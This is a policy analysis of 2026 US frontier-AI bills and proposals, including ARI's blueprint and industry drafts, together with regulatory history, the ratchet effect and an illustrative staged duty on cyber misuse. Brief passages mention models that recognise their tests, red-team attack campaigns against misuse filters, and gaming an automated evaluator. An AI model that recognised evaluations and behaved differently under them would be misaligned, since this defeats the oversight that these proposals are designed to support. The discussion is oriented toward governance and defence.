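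The bill is better at keeping methods current. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write three sets of rules: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, licensing rules for assessors, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant. The Under Secretary would then review the minimum requirements every year. Even if the Under Secretary missed the 180-day deadline, the duty to publish a framework would still take effect a year after enactment, because the bill itself imposes it.

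To get a licence, an assessor would have to explain how it will keep its benchmarks up to date. It would lose the licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, so it could not continue using a test that every leading model passes. It would also lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

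Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that AI is too hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Freedman favours competing assessors who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But catastrophes are so rare that a careless assessor might go years without one. Bullock warns that auditors could compete on leniency under the Illinois law, because companies choose and pay them and can look for the least troublesome. Federal licensing could limit this by setting minimum requirements for assessments and rules on conflicts of interest.

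Every two years, the Under Secretary would review the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the Act, but could only raise them, so the reviews could only narrow the law's coverage. If better training methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with half of the 10²⁶ operations that define a frontier model, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it. Allowing changes in both directions would fix this.

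The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. Under the July version, federal officials could restrict a model because of such a risk only through this process, which would make it harder to repeat the improvised June order. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day.

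Trahan has since revised the bill to let stronger state laws stand. The July version would have overridden state laws on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as the least prescriptive of the three main bills before Congress, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

### Approval before release

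Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. Independent verification organizations would do the assessments. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors at all AI companies, instead of relying on those that volunteer.

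Requiring approval puts the burden of poor measurement on the developer, because a regulator can keep a model off the market when the evidence is inconclusive. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices, for example, could neither establish nor rule out that AI models double the success rate, and a licensing regulator could refuse approval on that basis. An official using the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which that trial could not establish, so the model would stay on the market.

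A licensing regulator can also tighten its requirements in practice by asking for better evidence as tests improve. But it could just as easily accept weaker evidence, unless the law requires it to publish its reasons for each approval.

### Government testers and limits on growth

Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" that will adapt as the technology changes (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

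The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing a model. Hashim and colleagues think this power, combined with a power to require human oversight, would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Such a limit requires a way to measure growth. On the benchmark index used by Anterola and colleagues, a limit of twice the earlier trend would have ruled out the pace that Anthropic reached with Claude Mythos Preview. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but better methods could still raise capabilities. The draft has companies specify the limits, so their effect would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject a generous one.

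Another House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This would provide a baseline for setting a later limit, but tracking alone would not slow the trend.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, so the government could act on an obvious danger in the meantime, but it would not yet have standards for less obvious ones.

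### ARI's rising floor

ARI's blueprint explains in the most detail how federal standards could tighten. It would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the computing threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

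Each developer would publish a framework covering five kinds of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. In the framework, the developer would have to explain why its tests are sufficient, which results trigger safeguards, and when it will notify the government. The regulator could add kinds of risk but not remove these five. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the main risks it tracks, which such a law would not have allowed.

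After developers file their first frameworks, the regulator would set minimum standards and revise them on a fixed cycle. It would draw on companies' published commitments, CAISI's analysis, independent research and examiners' findings. In ARI's words, "Proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it". If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the next standard could require it of everyone. The EPA's floor for toxic pollutants is an average, but ARI's is a judgement, so the regulator could demand more than any company had yet achieved. It could then act when the whole industry is careless, but it would also be more likely to make a mistaken or impossible demand.

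ARI would let the regulator relax technical requirements if safety science improved, but would never let safety margins fall below those of the previous cycle. For example, a standard might require two misuse filters that together let through no more than 1 attack in 1,000. If a new filter met that limit alone, the regulator could stop requiring two without lowering protection.

The rule is less clear when the test improves instead of the filter. A more accurate test needs a smaller allowance for error, so the regulator could relax the required test result without reducing protection. A law that barred any reduction in protection would allow this, but one that barred any reduction in the allowance would not. A statute based on the blueprint should specify which reduction it bars. It would also need a way to show that protection had not fallen, which is easy for filters but very hard for the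 risk of a biological attack.

The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, following a review by the Government Accountability Office. This would force lawmakers to look at the evidence, but if they did nothing, the minimum standards would lapse. A law could instead keep the last standards in force until Congress replaced them.

### Three phases of outside verification

ARI's proposal separates checking whether a developer follows its framework from judging whether the framework meets federal standards. Private assessors could eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge adequacy. The July FRONTIER Act instead has private assessors judge adequacy, the question that depends most on unreliable risk estimates.

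ARI says that no healthy market of private assessors exists yet, and would bring them in by phases.

| Phase | Who examines each developer's compliance |
|---|---|
| One | The government alone |
| Two | The government and an accredited assessor chosen by the developer |
| Three | Two accredited assessors, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government |

Testing for each kind of risk would move to the next phase separately, once an official certified that there were enough accredited assessors under fixed criteria. Cyber testing could therefore reach phase three while biological testing stayed in phase one. The government would still do some examinations in every phase, partly so it could repeat private assessors' work.

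These criteria concern capacity, but phase two could also show whether measurement was maturing. With five developers and five kinds of risk, each cycle would produce 25 pairs of examinations, with one in each pair done by the government and the other by a private assessor. ARI would investigate any marked difference. A law could go further and require close agreement in most pairs before a risk moved to phase three.

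Developers would pay assessors through a fund run by the regulator. Assessors would have to rotate, and each could earn only a limited share of its revenue from any one developer. They might have some protection from liability while the government was examining the same risk, but would lose it once others relied on their work.

The blueprint's handling of disputes could prove stricter than its standards. In ARI's example, if someone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should halt further development or deployment until the dispute is settled. Estimates of AI risk already differ more than tenfold, so disputes could be frequent. The blueprint does not specify who may raise a dispute or how long it may last.

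In an emergency, the government could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how much of their AI research is automated, and report any material change within four business days. The reports would rely on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of that work's results that people review. No company would face a penalty just for a truthful disclosure, which gives companies less reason to avoid looking for bad news, although a disclosure could still lead to stricter reporting or a tougher standard later.

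### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes building on the state laws and adding yearly independent audits. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and the company would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

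OpenAI argues that a new institution should take on duties gradually, as its staff, funding and powers grow. This is sensible, given how often the EPA missed deadlines it lacked the staff to meet. But the proposal gives no date or test for deciding when CAISI is ready, so the mandatory evaluations might never begin. OpenAI also wants CAISI to urgently develop measures of AI self-improvement, which could support stricter duties later.

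Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, is more rigid. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

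One argument for involving a court is that a judge would require officials to state their evidence, whereas in June the government ended public access to Anthropic's model with no due process. But judges would have to resolve technical disputes that specialists have not settled, and would be more likely to allow release when unsure. ARI's 72-hour order also involves a court, but the model stays offline while the government seeks an extension.

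Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, which is the larger obstacle to tightening. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could make the rules stricter, even if better tests became available every year. Hashim still credits the draft with good provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

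### Speed, discretion and cost

A federal agency usually has to propose a rule, take comments and defend the result, which is slow compared with the pace of AI development. Anthropic's draft would avoid this delay by having no such rules, while ARI tries to compensate for it with emergency orders and quarterly reports. Another option is to let the regulator update the list of tests quickly but require the full procedure for changes to the tolerated level of risk.

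Companies fear that a regulator with discretion will issue arbitrary orders like the one in June, while safety advocates have reason to fear that it will do too little. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns, but still thinks Congress should create the powers now, because expertise takes years to build and political will may arrive suddenly. A fixed review date helps against an unwilling regulator only if someone can sue when the regulator misses it.

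Testing costs may be manageable because there are so few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's proposal, suggests that with about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. It also warns that mandatory evaluation would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

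The effect of a smaller budget would depend on what happens when a review is late. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model anyway, so cutting CAISI's staff would weaken the law without anyone amending it. Under a strict approval rule, developers would have to wait, which would give them a reason to lobby for a well-funded regulator, but also to press it to approve models it had barely tested.

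## What the cases share, where they differ, and how an AI obligation could tighten by stages

The federal bills of 2026 differ on what should happen when a regulator falls behind, as regulators in older industries often did. In the table, "years taken" runs from the original rule to its main change, unless the entry gives another starting point.

| Case | Kind of rule | What regulators could measure | What triggered change | Direction | Years taken | Result |
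|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust | Outcome-based, technology-forcing | Grams per mile | Dates in the statute, then requests for delay | Stricter, but late | 10 to 24 | Far cleaner cars |
| Toxic air pollutants | Outcome-based, with a floor at the level of the best plants | Emissions, and cancer risk roughly | Review dates and lawsuits over missed ones | Stricter or unchanged, with some reversals since 2025 | 32 to issue almost all the limits | Limits for nearly all 169 industries |
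| Carcinogens in food | Ban on any amount | Cancer in animals, and ever smaller traces | New animal tests and finer instruments | Stricter automatically, until Congress exempted pesticides | 38 | Bans on trivial risks |
| PFAS in drinking water | Outcome-based | About 4 parts per trillion | A new EPA rule | Stricter, though the EPA wants to withdraw part | In dispute after 2 | Limits still in force |
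| Nuclear plants | Prescriptive, then partly risk-based | Failures of parts, not meltdowns | Accidents and better models, later a presidential order | Stricter at first, then looser | 23 from the first full risk study to a general guide | Small relaxations, with the main barriers kept |
| Twin-engine aircraft | Prescriptive, then outcome-based | Engine shutdowns | The engines' service record | Longer routes, more reliable engines | 32 | Up to 330 minutes from an airport, instead of 60 |
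| British oil platforms | Process-based, with risk calculations | Near misses, not disasters | A disaster, then misuse of the calculations | Stricter, then less numerical | 4 from the disaster to safety cases, 13 more to drop required calculations | Good accident record, cause uncertain |
| New Zealand houses | Outcome-based | Almost nothing until walls leaked | Widespread rot | More exact | 10 | Repairs estimated at NZ$11.3 billion |
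| Bank capital | Fixed formula using banks' own estimates | Trading losses daily, loan defaults slowly | The 2008 financial crisis | Looser, then a limit on the savings | 16 from German adoption to the output floor's planned start | Banks understated risk |

Regulators usually measured something earlier and more common, such as exhaust emissions or engine shutdowns, rather than the harm they most wanted to prevent. This worked well when outsiders could repeat the measurement. In New Zealand nobody took such measurements, so the first real evidence of how a wall system performed was rotten timber.

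Who gained from better measurement also mattered. Airlines and nuclear plant owners had a reason to collect years of data because good results earned them a looser rule. Chemical plants gained little from a better estimate of their neighbours' cancer risk, and most of those reviews took lawsuits to complete. German banks had the same incentive as the airlines, but they supplied estimates instead of engine counts, and the estimates were too low. A regulator can therefore get firms to pay for measurement by starting with a strict rule and letting them earn a looser one, as long as someone else can check the results.

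The Delaney clause is the only case in which better measurement changed a rule without any further decision. In the other cases, the change also required a court, a disaster, a politician or a firm asking for relief. Apart from the PFAS dispute and the first British safety cases, the changes took at least ten years. These nine cases are well known partly because something went notably right or wrong, so they cannot show how often rules adapt in general.

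### Rules designed to change

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, investigated how common planned adaptation is. They define it as committing in advance to re-examine a rule and systematically gathering new evidence for that re-examination. They found 32 American initiatives that supposedly revised old rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment, but only five met this definition.

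For more than half, the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or that they had changed anything of substance. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some other agencies either gathered evidence or changed rules, but did not do both. The federal highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule that the agency had adjusted as a result.

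The survey was informal and may have missed some programmes. But Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, also describe progress as slow, although every president since the 1970s has called for such reviews. They partly blame a mismatch between the institutions that carry out reviews and the goals of those reviews, which may be to check whether a rule is still relevant, improve it, or learn lessons for future rules.

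The EPA's review of its air quality standards for six common pollutants is the most developed of the five programmes. Congress required a review every five years from 1980. Outside scientists check a summary of the evidence before officials consider whether to change a limit. The EPA missed deadlines and began several reviews only after lawsuits, but it completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others.

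For airborne particles, Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. The original standard covered all suspended particles, out of concern about visible smoke. When studies linked illness more strongly to smaller particles, the EPA switched to those under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. If the reviews could only have changed the level of the original limit, the EPA might have ended up with a very strict limit on the wrong particles. An AI regulator would likewise need to be able to replace a test as well as change its passing score.

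In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. McCray and colleagues also find that outsiders such as Congress imposed these arrangements on the agencies. Agencies have some good reasons to resist, since it is hard to enforce a rule that might soon disappear, and reviews use up money they need for new rules. But a scheduled review gives researchers and their funders a reason to study the question, which they lack if everyone regards the rule as permanent.

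A regulator can also build an experiment into the rule. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) suggests that agencies should sometimes design a rule so they can test whether it works and easily readjust it. There are too few frontier AI developers to compare one group with another, but a developer could apply a stricter misuse filter to a random half of its customer accounts and report the difference.

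Adaptive licensing of drugs offers a model for staged release. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye 2016) describes how a drug gets earlier but conditional approval, limited to patients for whom the benefits justify the risks. Registries and electronic health records then track what happens to those patients, and the regulator adjusts the licence.

### Four triggers and who certifies them

A law can tie changes in a duty to set dates, the best performer's results, a measurement milestone or an incident. Each trigger requires someone to certify that its condition has been met, and that person should not stand to gain from the decision.

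A fixed date requires the least judgement, because anyone can see that it has passed. If the law lets outsiders sue, a court can enforce the deadline. But the evidence may not be ready by then, or may have been ready for a year, so a date is better for forcing a decision than for dictating what it should be.

If the standard follows the best performer, an independent tester has to certify what that developer achieved, and the regulator must then judge whether other developers could do the same. The duty tightens as the best developer's safeguards improve, but it may still lag behind the danger, since attackers may be improving faster than those safeguards.

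A measurement milestone needs a technical body that can compare results from different test teams. The body should have no power to change the duty, or it might adjust its view of the evidence to suit the duty it wants. Auditing could have milestones too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. It recommends the lowest, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that higher level, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word.

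The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. A law could require each level once it became feasible. Brundage and colleagues propose that a non-profit body oversee the auditors. It could withdraw their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

American aviation separates incident investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and looks for patterns in near misses, while the FAA decides whether to change the rules. The board used to be part of the same department as the FAA. In 1974 cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners, and critics accused the FAA and others of resisting the board's recommendations for fixing them. Congress then made the board independent. The board has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations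 across all forms of transport, and McCray and colleagues report that the responsible authorities have adopted over 80 percent.

An AI incident should usually trigger a review rather than a fixed change in the duty, because the cause may be something the duty doesn't cover. Investigators would need the power to inspect the developer's records within days, before the developer replaces the model.

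### Waiting until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose a milestone based partly on cost. They expect AI systems to do much of the work of complying with regulation, such as running evaluations, watching for incidents and filing reports. Under their "automatability trigger", a duty would take effect only once AI could do most of the work of complying with it. O'Keefe and Frazier generally take opposite sides on how heavily to regulate AI. The trigger would limit the burden on companies while putting a safety duty into law in advance, and it would give software firms reason to expect a market for compliance tools.

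O'Keefe and Frazier's example is a bill that would fine anyone who exported certain AI models without authorisation. The bill would cover models that used more than $10 million of computing in training and either raised an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50 percent or halved the cost of engineering one. It would take effect a month after the Commerce Secretary determined that an automated system could identify such models. The system could wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of harmless models and miss no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones. It would also have to be available to all covered firms on fair terms, cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation, and produce a summary that people could review. These figures are only illustrations.

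The error rates would be very hard to certify. Showing that the system misses fewer than 1 percent of dangerous models would require testing it on about 300 of them without a miss, by the 3/n rule for clean test records. Far fewer frontier models exist. Researchers would also have to run the slow human trials that the system is supposed to replace, to know which models were dangerous. They could make hundreds of variants of a few models, but success on those might not carry over to a new design.

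O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous capabilities might arrive before compliance becomes cheap, so the duty could start too late. The trigger is therefore a poor fit for the largest developers, since a company that spends $1 billion on AI can already afford a human trial. It makes more sense for deciding when to extend a duty to smaller companies, for which a trial might be too expensive.

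Automation can't reduce the burden of every duty, either. If a law requires a developer to wait six months before releasing a model's files, better software won't shorten the wait. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that a malicious developer could use the automated evaluator to train a model, rewarding the model for whatever the evaluator rates as dangerous.

### The ratchet effect

Rules that tighten as firms perform better can discourage them from improving. Economists noticed this in Soviet planning. Bhaskar (2014) explains that when a factory met or beat its target, planners raised the target for later years, so the manager had less reason to try hard. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) modelled the manager's choice as a trade-off between a reward now and harder targets later.

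A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a firm earns a reward b for each unit by which it beats its target and loses b for each unit by which it falls short. Next year's target rises by a share L of any overperformance, or falls by the same share of any shortfall. The firm discounts future money at an annual rate r.

If the firm does one unit better for a single year, it gains b at once. Next year its target is higher by L, which costs it bL. Because it now falls short, the target starts to come down again, so the extra burden is L(1 − L) in the following year, L(1 − L)² in the year after, and so on. In today's money, these losses add up to:

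bL/(1 + r) + bL(1 − L)/(1 + r)² + … = bL/(r + L)

Subtracting them from b leaves the real reward:

b − bL/(r + L) = b/(1 + L/r)

With L = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the reward falls to a sixth of b. The fraction is the same if the improvement is permanent. Suppose a developer gains $6 million in new business for each percentage point by which it beats its target for blocking attacks, and a year of extra monitoring would cost $2 million and add one point. The monitoring is worth buying if the target is fixed, but the ratchet reduces its value to $1 million, so the developer would not buy it.

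A legal ratchet can be harsher, because the target never comes down. If the developer in the example has one good year and then returns to its old performance, it loses bL every year from then on. Those losses have a present value of bL/r, or 5b, so the good year leaves it worse off by 4b. An anti-backsliding clause on targets that follow performance would therefore discourage any improvement that a developer isn't sure it can repeat. The clause would do less damage if it applied to the protection of the public, or to a minimum that every developer can already meet.

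The regulator could remove the effect by publishing a schedule of future targets and sticking to it whatever firms achieve. This would make L zero and restore the full reward. But regulators often can't make such a promise convincing. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) argue in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that planners in practice rarely commit to a rule for revising targets. In their model, the planner may have to offer better terms at first to persuade a productive firm to reveal what it can do.

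Another remedy is to base the target on the industry average. With five developers, the average would rise by only a fifth of any one developer's improvement, which cuts L from 0.5 to 0.1 and lets each developer keep half the reward. This assumes that the developers don't agree to hold back.

Competition may also help. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models how a firm that finds a cheap way to comply can gain from a stricter standard, because the standard raises its rivals' costs more than its own. Whirlpool, for example, invested in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency rules. Puller finds that a regulator free to revise its standard can sometimes induce more innovation than one that commits to a standard in advance. The model assumes that everyone knows each firm's costs and that research spending reliably produces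 results, neither of which holds for AI safeguards. The model also gives regulators reason to be suspicious when a leading developer asks for a standard that only it can meet.

A separate charge could reward improvement beyond the standard. Sweden taxes nitrogen oxide emissions from factories and power plants, while local regulators set emission limits. A plant that can cut emissions cheaply does so to save tax, which shows the regulator that the plant could afford a stricter limit. *The informational value of environmental taxes* (Ambec and Coria, 2021) finds that regulators updated limits more often, and tightened them more, for firms that paid the tax than for exempt ones. Its theory predicts that some firms will still hide their low costs to avoid a tighter limit. An AI regulator could similarly charge developers for each successful attack in independent tests, even when they meet the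 required standard.

The effect may be weaker in practice than in theory. *The Ratchet Effect*, which used annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rose after good results but found no ratchet effect on incentives, especially where firms could make credible long-term commitments. But managers who work for the same company for years may trust it more than an AI developer trusts a regulator whose leadership changes with each election.

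### A rule that charges for uncertainty

A regulator can fix the tolerated risk and require developers to allow for what they don't know, so that the duty isn't tied to performance. The numbers below are illustrative and aren't proposed in any of the sources.

Suppose the law tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of some catastrophe and applies this limit to the 95th percentile of the risk estimate. The assessors must therefore be 95 percent confident that the true risk is below the limit. Suppose also that their median estimate, which they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, is 1 in 100,000.

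| Ratio of the 95th percentile to the median | 95th percentile | Result | Highest median that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 in 10,000 | Fails | 1 in 300,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 20,000 | Passes | 1 in 50,000 |

The developer that fails can add safeguards until its median is two thirds lower, or pay for research that narrows the range to ten times the median or less. The rule gives it a reason to improve measurement, as the aviation rules did for airlines, without changing the limit. If the estimates follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the assessors in the first row think there is about a 13 percent chance that the true risk exceeds the limit, and those in the second row think the chance is about 1 percent.

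The obvious way to cheat is to report a narrow range, though a developer's experts may also do this honestly because people are often overconfident. The regulator could start everyone at a ratio of 30 and let independent assessors approve a lower one only after their earlier ranges had contained the right answer about as often as they should. If two competent teams produced medians that differed tenfold, the range would have to cover both.

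The rule should apply to all of a developer's models together, because risks add up across models, as they did across the types of accident for which Norway set separate limits.

### One duty in three stages

A single obligation can combine these ideas. The example is about the use of AI models for cyberattacks, because cyber risk will probably be the first catastrophic risk that assessors can measure well. All the numbers are again illustrative.

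| Stage | What the developer must do | When the stage begins | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: safeguards and process | Screen requests, protect the model's files, report near misses, follow a published test plan, and offer the strongest hacking abilities only to vetted customers | When the law takes effect | |
| Two: tested threshold | Show that independent attackers defeat the safeguards in no more than 1 in 100 campaigns | When separate test teams get similar results and find most planted weaknesses | May offer those abilities to the public |
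| Three: risk limit with a fixed floor | Keep the 95th percentile of the estimated yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people, with the models' help, below 1 in 10,000 | When assessors' forecasts of common attacks prove reliable and their risk estimates agree | May replace safeguards above the floor |

The first stage requires something an inspector can check, and later stages set more exact requirements. At each stage the developer gains more freedom by proving more, so it has a reason to help improve the tests. If the first stage were easy and the second hard, developers would have a strong incentive to delay better measurement.

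A campaign in stage two means everything one attacker tries until the developer closes the account. Counting single requests would make the safeguards look better than they are, because real attackers rephrase a request and try again. The threshold would tighten on a published schedule, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 300 after two years and 1 in 1,000 after four. Because the schedule would not depend on results, a developer that beat the threshold early would not face a stricter one sooner. By the 3/n rule, showing compliance with each threshold would take about 300, 900 and 3,000 campaigns, respectively, without a success. Most of the attackers would therefore have to be automated, with people checking a sample.

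Before stage two could begin, two teams would separately test the safeguards of the same five models. Their success rates would have to agree within a factor of two for at least four of the models, and each team would have to find at least nine in ten of the weaknesses that other researchers had planted. If the teams ran too few campaigns, their rates could differ by more than a factor of two by chance. For example, if the true rate is 1 in 100 and two good teams run 300 campaigns each, one could easily report two successes and the other five. With 3,000 campaigns, each team would expect about 30 successes, and chance would rarely put their rates a factor of two apart.

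For stage three, assessors would publish 20 forecasts of frequent events, such as yearly ransomware losses in a particular industry, each with a 90 percent range. At least 17 of the results would have to fall within their ranges. Accurate assessors would pass this test about 87 percent of the time, while assessors whose ranges contained the result only 70 percent of the time would pass about 11 percent of the time. These percentages assume that the forecasts are independent, so 20 forecasts that all depended on the same ransomware group would not qualify. Two teams' estimates of the catastrophic risk itself would also have to agree within a factor of three.

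A good record on ransomware is weak evidence about an attack that kills 1,000 people, which is why there is a fixed floor. Screening, file security, incident reports and the stage-two threshold would continue to apply in stage three, however low the estimated risk. The estimate could justify replacing only other safeguards, such as a waiting period before each release.

An independent measurement board would certify that each stage could begin, and the regulator would enforce the duty and set the tolerated risk. If the board had not certified stage two within two years, it would have to publish its reasons. The limit on public access would meanwhile remain, so the law would protect the public even if the board never acted.

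Measurement can also get worse. A new model might recognise the tests, the two teams might start to disagree, or one team might miss the planted weaknesses. The board would then close the later stage to new models immediately and to existing ones within 90 days, unless the developer could show that the fault did not affect them. The developer would return to the previous stage, which has stricter limits on access, so it would gain nothing from making a model hard to test. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true.

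Not every risk would reach stage three. Biological misuse might stay in stage one for years, because nobody can check forecasts of such rare attacks. For automated AI research, a risk limit might never make sense, and the law might have to rely on human oversight and limits on the pace of that research.

### Where the staged duty could fail

AI progress could outpace the reviews. If a developer kept up the pace at which Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, it would release about five new models during a two-year review. The duty would therefore have to apply tests at each release, and the board would need the power to replace an outdated test within weeks, with full rulemaking reserved for changes in the tolerated risk. When the board fell behind, the stricter stage would stay in force. This would protect the public but could also keep harmless, useful models from being released, and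 pressure on the board to certify a stage on little evidence would grow.

Companies could also capture the board. They employ many of the people able to run the tests, and board staff may hope to work for them later. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties and requiring a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry, in either direction. Fees from all developers could fund the board, as in Illinois, so that no single company could threaten its budget. Letting outsiders sue when the board misses a decision would help prevent inaction. Developers would still have good commercial reasons to ask the legislature to remove the stage-one limits, and these measures would not stop them.

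False precision is mainly a danger in stage three. A developer could produce a detailed estimate of 1 in 40,000 that depended on a guess about how many attackers exist. The uncertainty rule would require a wide range for that guess, and the floor would limit the damage if the range was still too narrow. If assessors could not justify any range, stage three should not begin, and the tested threshold would still be enforceable.

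The law could also lock in today's technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite past computing thresholds as a warning. California's failed 2024 bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Within weeks of the governor's veto, they write, OpenAI released o1, which improved by using more computing power on each answer rather than a much larger training run. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, similarly criticizes the EU's threshold and warns that too much detail can become a trap when the technology changes.

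Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies instead of models, for example those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. They think the main task of early regulation may be to gather evidence about the risks. Stage one could cover companies in the same way, and the near-miss reports and test plans from that stage would supply some of the evidence. But a spending threshold would miss a small company that cheaply copied a leading model's abilities, so the regulator would need the power to add a developer whose model performed as well on the dangerous tasks as a covered company's model.

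The safeguards in stage one could become outdated too. Screening each request separately may stop working if attackers learn to split an attack into many harmless-looking requests across several accounts. The law could let a developer replace any listed safeguard with another that did at least as well in the same independent test. New Zealand's building code allowed such alternatives, but without a reliable test of whether they kept the rain out. Until a reliable test existed for a particular safeguard, a developer who wanted to use an alternative would have to keep the listed safeguard as well.
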